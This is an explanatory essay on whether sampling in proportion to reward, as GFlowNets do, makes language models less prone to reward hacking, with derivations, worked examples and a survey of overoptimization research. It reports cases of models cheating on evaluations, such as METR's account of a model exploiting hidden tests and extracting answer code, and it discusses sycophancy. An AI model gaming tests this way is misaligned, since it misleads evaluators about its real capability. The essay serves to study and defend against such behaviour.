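# Whether sampling in proportion to reward makes language models less prone to reward hacking

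## What are reward hacking and sampling in proportion to reward?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring, without doing what the score is meant to measure. In language models it comes up mostly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual methods push a model towards whatever scores highest. A smaller line of research aims instead for a model that produces each answer with probability proportional to its score, or reward, so that an answer with twice the reward appears twice as often. The main method of this kind is generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which came largely out of the Mila institute in Montreal in 2021. Some GFlowNet researchers expect such models to be less prone to reward hacking.

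### Training on a reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. It first learns these probabilities from a large body of text, and at that stage it is called the base model. Reinforcement learning then gives it prompts, assigns each of its answers a numerical reward, and raises the probability of answers with high rewards. Two widely used algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), are both designed to maximize the average reward. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) argues that this tends to concentrate probability on a single kind of answer, the one with the highest reward.

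The number has to come from something a computer can check or estimate. Liu and colleagues give as examples a right-or-wrong signal for mathematics and, for code, the share of unit tests (small automatic checks) that a program passes. For open-ended requests, developers usually train a second network to predict which answers human raters would prefer. In each case the number is a proxy for the true reward, which is what people actually want from the answer. The two differ wherever the tests have gaps or the second network predicts badly. Researchers call it overoptimization when pushing the proxy higher makes the true reward fall. To observe this in an experiment, they also need a stand-in for the true reward, often a better and more expensive scorer whose output they call the "gold" score.

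A maximizer is a system that ends up producing the answers with the highest proxy reward. Training can produce a maximizer, and so can selection. The simplest selection method, Best-of-N, draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

A recent example of reward hacking comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

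The cheating made the measurement itself nearly useless. METR was trying to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in terms of the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. With cheating attempts as failures, the estimate came to about 11.3 hours. With the same attempts as successes it went beyond 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and with the attempts thrown out it was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication; METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

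METR observed this during a test and does not attribute the behaviour to any particular training method in its post. It also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, cheating rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. These comparisons cannot show whether the training objective matters, because the companies' models differ in many other ways.

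### The maximizer and the proportional sampler

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A maximizer always answers D. A proportional sampler divides each reward by their total, 10, so it answers A 10% of the time, B 20%, C 30% and D 40%. The total is called the partition function, written Z. It is easy to compute for four answers, but for a language model it is a sum over every text the model could write, and there are too many texts to add up their rewards.

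The idea comes from drug discovery. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to propose batches of molecules for laboratory tests. Its reward was openly a proxy, a quickly computed prediction of the test results, and the tests were themselves a proxy for clinical trials. A method that maximized this reward would propose one molecule or a few near-copies of it. A varied batch is more useful if the prediction may be wrong about any one candidate, because laboratory tests then identify the good candidates and supply data to correct the reward. A chatbot user gets one answer and has no laboratory, so the argument does not carry over to language models unchanged.

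*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) brought GFlowNet fine-tuning to language models. This method trains a model so that its samples match a distribution defined by the reward. To compare it with reward maximization, the paper asked a model with six billion parameters for an integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The model's answers were far from uniform. PPO, which maximizes reward, trained it to give valid numbers but didn't correct the uneven distribution, because when every valid number gets the same reward, PPO's average update among them is zero. GFlowNet fine-tuning evened out the distribution.

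Hu and colleagues measured the change by KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which expresses how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all outputs y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P gives more probability to outputs that Q makes unlikely. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value. The divergence from the uniform distribution was 3.37 for the original model and 0.0000975 after GFlowNet fine-tuning. The reward in this example was correct, so the result shows that a language model can learn to match a distribution, but not what happens when the reward is wrong.

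### Three targets under one name

"Proportional to reward" covers at least three different targets in this literature, and they can give quite different answers to the same prompt.

The simplest version uses the reward alone, p(y) = R(y) / Z, as in the four-answer example and in the molecule work. R has to be positive, and the probabilities depend on where the reward scale starts. Adding 100 to every reward in the example flattens the sampler's probabilities to between 24.6% and 25.4%, although the differences between the rewards stay the same. For text, there are also far more gibberish strings of tokens than meaningful ones, so a sampler that follows the reward alone will write mostly gibberish unless gibberish gets almost no reward.

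Another target, p(y) = base(y) · r(y) / Z, multiplies the reward by the base model's probability. *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2024) treats this as Bayesian inference, where the base model is the prior, r(y) measures how well an output fits some condition, and the product is the posterior. If r is 1 for answers that pass a check and (practically) 0 for the rest, the target is the base model's distribution over the answers that pass. Hu and colleagues also use this kind of target, although they write it as a reward alone. To train a model to write chains of reasoning, they score a chain by the probability that the base model gives to the question, the chain and the correct answer together. Up to a constant, that equals the base model's probability of the chain times the probability of the correct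 answer after it.

The tilted distribution is p(y) = base(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z, where the inverse temperature β sets how strongly it favors higher reward. At β = 0 it is the base model itself, and as β grows it approaches a maximizer that picks the highest-reward output the base model can produce. Each extra point of reward multiplies an output's weight by e^β, so adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the distribution. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same target with a temperature α = 1/β.

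If the base model in the example gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the three targets come out like this:

| Answer | Reward | Base model | Reward alone | Base × r | Base × exp(βr), β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 10% | 29% | 15% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 20% | 34% | 24% |
| C | 3 | 15% | 30% | 26% | 32% |
| D | 4 | 5% | 40% | 11% | 29% |

With β = 3, the tilted distribution gives D 86% of the time. So a "proportional" sampler may produce the top-scoring answer anywhere from a ninth of the time to nearly always, depending on the target and the β its designers chose. KL divergence, which measures distance from the base model, is about 0.53 for the tilted distribution at β = 1 and 3.0 for a maximizer that always answers D.

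All of these can be written as the first target with a different R. *Solving Bayesian inverse problems with diffusion priors and off-policy RL* (2025) makes this point for the base-times-reward case, where the base model's probability acts as a weight on the reward. The target a paper states may differ from the one its loss trains toward, so it is necessary to check the loss. Liu and colleagues introduce their target as exp(βr) / Z, with no base model in it, but their training loss contains a frozen reference model. By their own analysis, training converges to a distribution proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(βr).

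### How trajectory balance trains towards a target

Since Z is infeasible to compute, a GFlowNet objective has to make probabilities proportional to R without adding up all the rewards. Most of the language-model work builds on trajectory balance, an objective from *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022). It rearranges p(y) = R(y) / Z into Z · p(y) = R(y) for every y, an equation one can check on a single output at a time.

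Training therefore treats Z as one more number to learn. The model writes an output y; its probability p(y) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The scorer returns R(y). The loss is the squared logarithm of the mismatch:

loss(y) = ( log [ Z · p(y) / R(y) ] )²

An update then changes the model and the guess for Z a little so as to reduce this loss, and the procedure repeats with a new output. (Molecules need an extra term, because one can assemble the same molecule in many orders. A text written from left to right has only one path to it, and the term drops out.)

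Suppose the model in the example starts with a probability of 25% for each answer and a guess of Z = 8, so Z · p(y) is 2 for every answer. When the model samples A, whose reward is 1, the product is twice the reward, and the update lowers A's probability and the guess for Z. When it samples D, whose reward is 4, the product is half the reward, and the update raises D's probability and the guess for Z. The product already equals B's reward. A guess of 8 can't give zero loss on all four answers, because the probabilities would have to be 1/8, 2/8, 3/8 and 4/8, which add up to 125%. Only Z = 10 can, and the probabilities are then proportional to the rewards.

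For the targets that include the base model, one puts base(y) · r(y) or base(y) · exp(βr(y)) in place of R(y). In the tilted case the loss becomes

( log Z + log [ p(y) / base(y) ] − βr(y) )²

Whitammer and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every possible output, the model samples exactly in proportion to R. The training outputs need not come from the model's current distribution, as long as every output has some chance of appearing, so Hu and colleagues could train on a mix of the model's own samples, samples drawn at an altered temperature, and stored earlier samples. Their loss also does not need a learned Z, because it compares the rewards of partial texts.

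The proof holds only if the loss is zero everywhere, and nobody who trains a large language model for a few hundred steps gets close to that. Liu and colleagues took FlowRL, an earlier method that learns a separate Z for each prompt, and replaced the learned Z with random noise. Average accuracy was 36.19% with the noise and 35.61% with the learned Z. They also counted exploding updates in 55 of the 421 training steps of a published FlowRL run. Their own method estimates log Z from the group of answers to each prompt, and they say their analysis describes where training would come to rest but does not guarantee that it gets there. Accuracy on test problems does not show how well a model matches its target. Theorems about proportional samplers therefore describe an ideal that trained models approximate to an unknown degree.

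### Where the claim comes from

For language models, the claim that such sampling guards against reward hacking goes back to an October 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues. The most explicit wording is in the paper's ethics statement, which lists safety research that might benefit from GFlowNet fine-tuning. One item is training on people's ratings or another reward from outside the model. There, according to the statement, "diverse sampling can help prevent 'reward hacking'" and overfitting to a misspecified target (a proxy with errors in it). Hu and colleagues offer this as a suggestion to other researchers and report no experiment testing it.

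They make a stronger claim when explaining why a GFlowNet-tuned model did much better than a PPO-tuned one on an arithmetic task. They argue that GFlowNet fine-tuning matches the whole distribution, so it avoids collapsing onto a single peak of the reward and is therefore robust to errors in the reward. To support the claim about robustness, they cite theoretical work by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied. They make a similar point about PPO in their introduction.

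The four-answer example shows the appeal of sampling in proportion to reward. If D's reward of 4 is a mistake, the maximizer gives the bad answer every time, while the sampler that follows the reward alone gives it 40% of the time. Other proposals that stop short of the maximum have the same appeal, such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution. But 40% is a high rate for a bad answer, and the tilted distribution at β = 3 would raise it to 86%. Hu and colleagues also did not test the setting their ethics statement discusses. In all four of their main tasks, the reward came from a language model's own probabilities, not from human feedback or an external reward.

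## Is a proportional sampler different from a regularised maximizer?

Developers who train a model on human preferences usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference model, to keep the model from exploiting errors in the learned reward, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The reference is typically the model as it was before reward training. A system trained this way is a regularised maximizer. Its optimum is the tilted distribution, which a GFlowNet can also be trained to sample from.

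### The derivation

Write p for the model in training and base for the reference. The regularised objective is

J(p) = E_p[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ base)

E_p[r(y)] is the average proxy reward of outputs drawn from p. The number 1/β is the price of each unit of KL divergence, so a small β makes it expensive to leave the base model. Multiplying by β and writing both terms as one sum gives

β · J(p) = Σ p(y) · [ βr(y) − log( p(y) / base(y) ) ] = Σ p(y) · log( base(y) · exp(βr(y)) / p(y) )

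Call the tilted distribution p\*. By definition p\*(y) = base(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z, so Z · p\*(y) can replace the numerator inside the logarithm:

β · J(p) = log Z + Σ p(y) · log( p\*(y) / p(y) ) = log Z − KL(p ‖ p\*)

Z doesn't depend on p, so training can change only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted distribution is the one best model. Its score is log Z / β.

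In the four-answer example with β = 1, the tilted distribution has an average reward of 2.76 and a divergence penalty of 0.53, for a score of 2.23. A model that always answers D has a reward of 4 but a penalty of 3.00, so it scores 1.00, less than the untrained base model, which has an average reward of 1.75 and no penalty.

The mathematics predates its use on language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and traces it to work on control as probabilistic inference. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explained its implications for fine-tuning. (Their β is the weight of the penalty, so it corresponds to 1/β in the formulas above.) Like Venkatraman and colleagues, they treat the base model as the prior. If rewards are never positive, exp(r(y)) can serve as the probability that text y is acceptable. Bayes' rule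 then gives the probability of each text, given that it is acceptable, as base(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z. In one of their examples, r is the log probability that a text is not offensive.

On this reading, training can fail in two ways. The target may misstate what people want, or the model may not reach the target. An error in the proxy reward is a flaw in the target, so a perfect sampler will reproduce it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy and that language models can exploit it. They distinguish reward errors from collapse, where a model ends up producing only the highest-scoring text. A pure maximizer would collapse even if the reward were exactly right, so a method can prevent collapse without correcting errors in the reward.

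### GFlowNet losses as reinforcement learning

The derivation shows that the two approaches share an optimum. Deleu and colleagues prove something stronger about relative trajectory balance, the version of trajectory balance that includes the base model. Its loss is the same, up to a constant factor, as the loss of Trust-PCL, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2018. For a whole text y, Trust-PCL squares the quantity

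r(y) − (1/β) · log( p(y) / base(y) ) − V

where V is a learned estimate of the best regularised score available for the prompt. That best score is log Z / β. Substituting it for V and multiplying by −β gives

log Z + log( p(y) / base(y) ) − βr(y)

which is exactly what trajectory balance squares in the tilted case. The two losses differ by the factor β², which affects the size of the training steps but not where they lead.

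Deleu and colleagues also re-examined an experiment that had seemed to favour relative trajectory balance, the GFlowNet method. Venkatraman and colleagues had trained models on a two-dimensional problem with 25 clusters of points, aiming to make some clusters more likely than others. Relative trajectory balance recovered the right proportions, while REINFORCE (a basic reinforcement learning algorithm) with a KL penalty missed some clusters. Deleu and colleagues traced the failure to the way the reward was set up, which changed the target distribution. When they corrected the reward and trained on data from outside the current model, REINFORCE recovered the proportions as accurately as relative trajectory balance. They still expect relative trajectory balance, or equally Trust-PCL, to have an advantage on harder tasks.

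The GFlowNet objective that Hu and colleagues used for language models has a similar relative. They state that for generating sequences it is equivalent to path consistency, an objective from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. That branch of the field adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's choices are, and needs no reference model. Repeating the derivation without a base model shows that p(y) = R(y) / Z maximizes

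E_p[log R(y)] + entropy(p)

So the sampler that answers A, B, C and D in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and 4 is also a regularised maximizer of the logarithm of the reward. Likewise, base(y) · r(y) / Z is the tilted distribution with log r as the reward and β = 1. Some later objectives divide log probabilities by the length of the text, which changes the optimum.

In the random-number experiment, PPO left the model's preferences among valid integers uneven. A KL penalty would not have evened them out either, because its optimum keeps the base model's proportions among equally rewarded answers. With an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, the optimum would be uniform across those answers. PPO and GFlowNet fine-tuning gave different results in that experiment because their objectives had different optima, and a reinforcement learning objective with the same optimum as GFlowNet fine-tuning would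 in principle have given the same result.

### Where real training departs from the shared optimum

The most important difference is β. For any two answers, the tilted distribution fixes the ratio of their probabilities:

p\*(D) / p\*(C) = [ base(D) / base(C) ] · exp( β · (r(D) − r(C)) )

If D has the higher reward, the ratio grows without limit as β grows. The penalty's weight 1/β shrinks to zero over the same range, so the objective turns into plain reward maximization. In the four-answer example this happens quickly:

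| β | Probability of D | Average reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.76 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 86% | 3.84 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 100% | 4 | 3.00 |

As the penalty weight approaches zero, the optimum divides the probability among any answers tied for the highest reward in the base model's proportions. Penalty weights in published work are often small. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1, which correspond to β between 1,000 and 10. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. At these values, the optimum is practically a maximizer when rewards differ by whole points, but a β of 10 only mildly favours higher-reward answers when rewards differ by hundredths of a point.

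Some developers use no penalty, which amounts to an infinite β. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty to zero throughout, arguing that it limits the exploration a model needs to find new ways of reasoning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty suits learned reward models, which were trained on data from the reference model, and may constrain reasoning training too much. Others do use the penalty when training reasoning models on checkable answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *APO* (2025) found that without it, models that handle both images and text learned faster at first on a mathematics benchmark, but their performance later declined and they did worse on general benchmarks.

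A divergence penalty does not hold a model near its starting point if the reference model is updated during training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline penalizes divergence from the recent version of the model that produced the current training data. This term steadies training, and without it GRPO collapsed in a test where the reward was rare and came only at the end. But if each round of training reached its optimum, the first would give a distribution proportional to base · exp(βr), the second would give base · exp(2βr), and the kth would give base · exp(kβr). After enough rounds the model would approach a maximizer, however large the penalty in each one.

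The algorithms can also differ when training stops short of its optimum. Standard policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from outputs of the current model or a very recent version of it, whereas trajectory balance can also use other outputs. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) shows that when the loss isn't zero, how close a trained model gets to its target depends on how well the training samples cover the outputs where the two still disagree. Methods other than GFlowNets can have this advantage too. Trust-PCL can use old data, and *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) describes a single squared loss that optimizes the KL-regularised objective whether or not the data comes from the current model.

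Better coverage could either increase or reduce reward hacking. PPO may never come across an exploit that the current model almost never writes. A method that stores unusual outputs and trains on them repeatedly is more likely to learn the exploit, and to produce it as often as the target distribution specifies.

The opposite risk is that training collapses onto a few kinds of output. The regularised objective penalises this only lightly. If a model omits outputs that make up a share m of the target and keeps the rest in proportion, its KL(p ‖ p\*) is only −log(1 − m). In the example at β = 1, a model that drops A and B but keeps C and D in their proper proportions scores 0.48 below the optimum, the same as the untrained base model. If reward-maximizing training collapses, as Hu and colleagues argue, and the few kinds of output that survive happen to be the exploits, the model will hack more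 often than its target distribution would.

### What Gao and colleagues measured in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the classic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which examines how the true reward changes as a system optimizes a proxy harder. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score, the gold score, as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. Finally, they optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, using either Best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

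The gold score rose at first and then, with enough optimization, fell. They fitted a curve to each method, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

Best-of-N: gold(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: gold(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a / (2b), and the second curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). For Best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 at N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

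Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their gold scores took longer to fall. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at nearly the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

The paper gives the example question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among a hundred, it was a confused sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it described a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55, so the rise and fall in gold score is clear only in averages over many questions.

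Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by two kinds of error. If the proxy is the gold score plus random noise, hard selection selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy. Normally distributed or bounded noise can't make the gold score fall. Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are more common, can behave differently. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better will keep giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helps.

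Gao and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty in all but one experiment, which varied the penalty and bears most directly on proportional sampling. At any given divergence, runs with a penalty reached higher proxy scores than runs without one, but no measurably higher gold scores. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and that PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy.

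The first half of this finding follows from the derivation. A perfect sampler draws from the tilted distribution, which maximizes J, so no other distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher average proxy reward. The extra proxy reward need not reflect a real improvement, and in this experiment it didn't.

### Later scaling studies

The rise and fall of the gold score does not depend on PPO or a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without an explicit reward. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence,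 although a quadratic in d did about as well as the curve.

Evidence on the penalty itself is mixed. The 2026 study of judges used a judge with 14 billion parameters as the proxy and a much larger one as the gold standard. The trained models hacked the reward to a similar degree at every penalty weight, including zero. But *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that, for PPO on an ordinary proxy, the penalized model did much better than the unpenalized one. The two results are compatible if the penalty works by limiting how far training goes. It would then help when an unpenalized run would have gone far past the peak, and do little when its weight is too small to stop the run before the peak. The 2025 paper also found that the penalty was unnecessary with a reward model trained to give cautious scores to unfamiliar answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking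 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards solutions where the reward is more accurate, which did better than a KL penalty across its experiments. Both approaches address the accuracy of the reward, which the choice of β does not change.

How large should β be, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of data behind the proxy. They model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with spread σ, and prove that no system within a KL budget K can gain more over the base model than

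σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where M is the number of human comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a budget of about log(pM), the comparisons cannot support any further gain, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Their experiments are unusually relevant because they include the tilted distribution itself. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from a reference model and weighted each by exp(β · proxy reward), which approximates the ideal sampler without training one. They also ran Best-of-N on the same answers. For both methods, the highest gold reward over the settings they tried grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The fits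 were almost equally good (R² of 0.991 for tilting and 0.992 for Best-of-N with the smallest proxy and noiseless labels). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The fits describe how the peak grows with data and do not rank the two methods. The peaks for tilting also depend on choosing the best β by gold score, which a developer with only the proxy can't do.

Choosing β is harder because a proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set often doesn't show how far developers can trust it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where they trained language models to write stories by DPO, with fresh answers at every step. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of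 stories, but judges that gave the verdict directly produced writers with a better peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. With one reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a writer trained with an untrained judge had reached by then. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, and the gold judge was trained on Reddit votes, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

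### Which comparison to make

An experiment that compares a GFlowNet-tuned model with one trained by PPO without a penalty changes both the target and the algorithm. If the GFlowNet model hacks less, the softer target may be the only reason, and PPO with a suitable penalty might do as well. To isolate the algorithm's effect, an experimenter would have to use the same base model, proxy and β for both. In theory, both would then reach the same final distribution, so any difference would come from incomplete training.

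One could test the softer target by varying β under a single algorithm and plotting true reward against both proxy reward and KL divergence. The KL plot alone could mislead, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than Best-of-N for the same amount of optimization. The claim that sampling in proportion to reward reduces hacking is a claim about finite β, and whether it holds depends on how much probability base(y) · exp(βr(y)) gives to outputs whose reward is wrong.

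## How often does a proportional sampler produce outputs that the reward wrongly prizes?

Suppose a language model has to write a program, and the proxy reward is the share of ten tests that the program passes. One test is faulty and rejects correct programs. In 98.99% of samples, the base model writes a program that passes none of the tests. In 1%, it writes a correct program, which scores 0.9 because of the faulty test. In the remaining 0.01%, it writes a hack that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, which scores 1.0.

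Under the tilted distribution, each type's weight is its base probability times exp(βr). At β = 5 the weights are 0.990 for ordinary programs, 0.01 · e^4.5 = 0.900 for genuine solutions and 0.0001 · e^5 = 0.0148 for hacks. They add up to 1.905, so hacks make up 0.78% of the output. The same calculation for other targets gives:

| Target | Ordinary | Genuine | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (β = 0) | 98.99% | 1% | 0.01% |
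| Base × exp(βr), β = 5 | 52.0% | 47.3% | 0.78% |
| β = 10 | 1.2% | 96.2% | 2.6% |
| β = 20 | under 0.001% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| β = 50 | practically 0 | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Base × r | 0 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Maximizer | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Up to about β = 10, a higher β mostly replaces ordinary programs with genuine solutions, because the gap between their rewards is 0.9. After that hardly any ordinary programs are left, and the gap of 0.1 between genuine solutions and hacks starts to matter:

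P(hack) / P(genuine) = (0.0001 / 0.01) · exp(0.1β)

Hacks become more common than genuine solutions at β = log(100) / 0.1, or about 46. If genuine solutions scored only 0.5, this would happen at about β = 9. The share of genuine solutions peaks at 96.6% near β = 11 and then falls, the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The average proxy reward keeps rising with β.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of rewards, so however small the gap, it returns a hack whenever at least one of the N draws is a hack. This happens 9.5% of the time at N = 1,000 and 63% at N = 10,000.

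In this example the proportional sampler hacks far less often than the maximizer, as its supporters expect, but its hacks still add up over many outputs. At β = 5, a million outputs contain about 7,800 hacks, compared with 100 from the base model. A system that submits 100 programs has a 54% chance of submitting at least one hack. The low rate also makes the problem harder to notice. Anyone who inspects a single output of the maximizer sees the hack, but a reviewer who reads 100 outputs of the sampler has a 46% chance of seeing none.

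### Base rates and the number of hacking strings

Many checks give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a hack that passes gets the same reward as a genuine solution. At every β, the sampler therefore produces the two in the same ratio as the base model, which is one hack per hundred solutions with the base rates above. A maximizer that breaks ties in the base model's proportions would produce the same ratio.

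On a harder task, the same calculation can give mostly hacks. Suppose the base model solves the problem once in a million attempts and hacks the check once in ten thousand, and both score 1. Hacks then outnumber solutions 100 to 1 at every β, so softer selection can't improve that ratio. At β = 10, 68% of the outputs are hacks and 0.7% are solutions. A smaller β reduces both and leaves more ordinary failures. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by r gives 99% hacks, and so does the maximizer.

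Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general formula for any kind of undesirable output. If the base model produces it with probability p, tilting changes that probability by

p · (1 − p) · (m_bad − m_other) / Z

where m_bad is the base model's average of exp(βr) over the undesirable outputs and m_other the same average over all the rest. For the hacks above at β = 5, m_bad is 148 and m_other is 1.89, and the formula gives the rise from 0.01% to 0.78%. The factor p · (1 − p) means that a base model that almost never produces the behaviour is partly protected, but exp(βr) can overwhelm that protection as β grows.

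The two averages can also change order as β increases. Suppose undesirable answers typically score 0.2 and good answers 0.5, but one undesirable answer in ten thousand scores 1.5. Tilting then makes undesirable answers rarer than they were without it when β is below about 9, and more common when β is higher, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few extreme scores. A reward can therefore do well in a test at a low β and fail badly at a higher one. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement over correction, and tilting shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

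Approximating the tilted distribution by reweighting samples, as Aouad and colleagues did, can miss rare hacks altogether. They drew 8,192 answers for each prompt, and a pool of that size has a 44% chance of missing an output that the base model writes once in ten thousand attempts. When the output is missing, the reweighted sampler cannot produce it at any β, so their results provide little evidence about exploits this rare.

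It doesn't matter whether the 0.01% of hacks is one text or a billion if the target includes the base model, but if the target is the reward alone, the sampler produces hacks more often when there are more of them. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to any answer that opens with a certain phrase, whatever follows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten free tokens after the phrase make about 10^47 different texts, and each gets its own share of the probability. A genuine answer has far fewer variants, since most changes would spoil it.

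A sampler can hack even where a maximizer would not. If 1,000 genuine texts score 1, a million hacking texts score 0.1, and we ignore all other texts, a sampler that follows the reward alone hacks 99% of the time, while a maximizer writes only genuine answers. The same can happen with the tilted distribution if β is small and the base model often produces an exploit that scores moderately well.

### When errors in the reward have no ceiling

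In all these examples the proxy reward has a fixed maximum, or at least no extreme values, but learned reward models can give scores of any size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty still protects the true reward when scores are unbounded. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The answer depends on how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger.

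A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, that is, if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some model has an average proxy reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence from the base model below any chosen number. To construct it, they pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, where c is the gain they want. They scale all other outputs down evenly. The average reward rises by about c or more, since a fraction c/t of the outputs now scores at least t. The KL cost is roughly

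(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

Suppose the base model's outputs have a proxy reward above t with probability t⁻³, so that rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A new model that gives 1% of its probability to those outputs raises the average proxy reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the base model. Giving 0.001% to outputs with rewards above 1,000,000 produces the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003. If rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, giving 1% to outputs with rewards above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 5,000, and the divergence needed for the same gain would grow with t.

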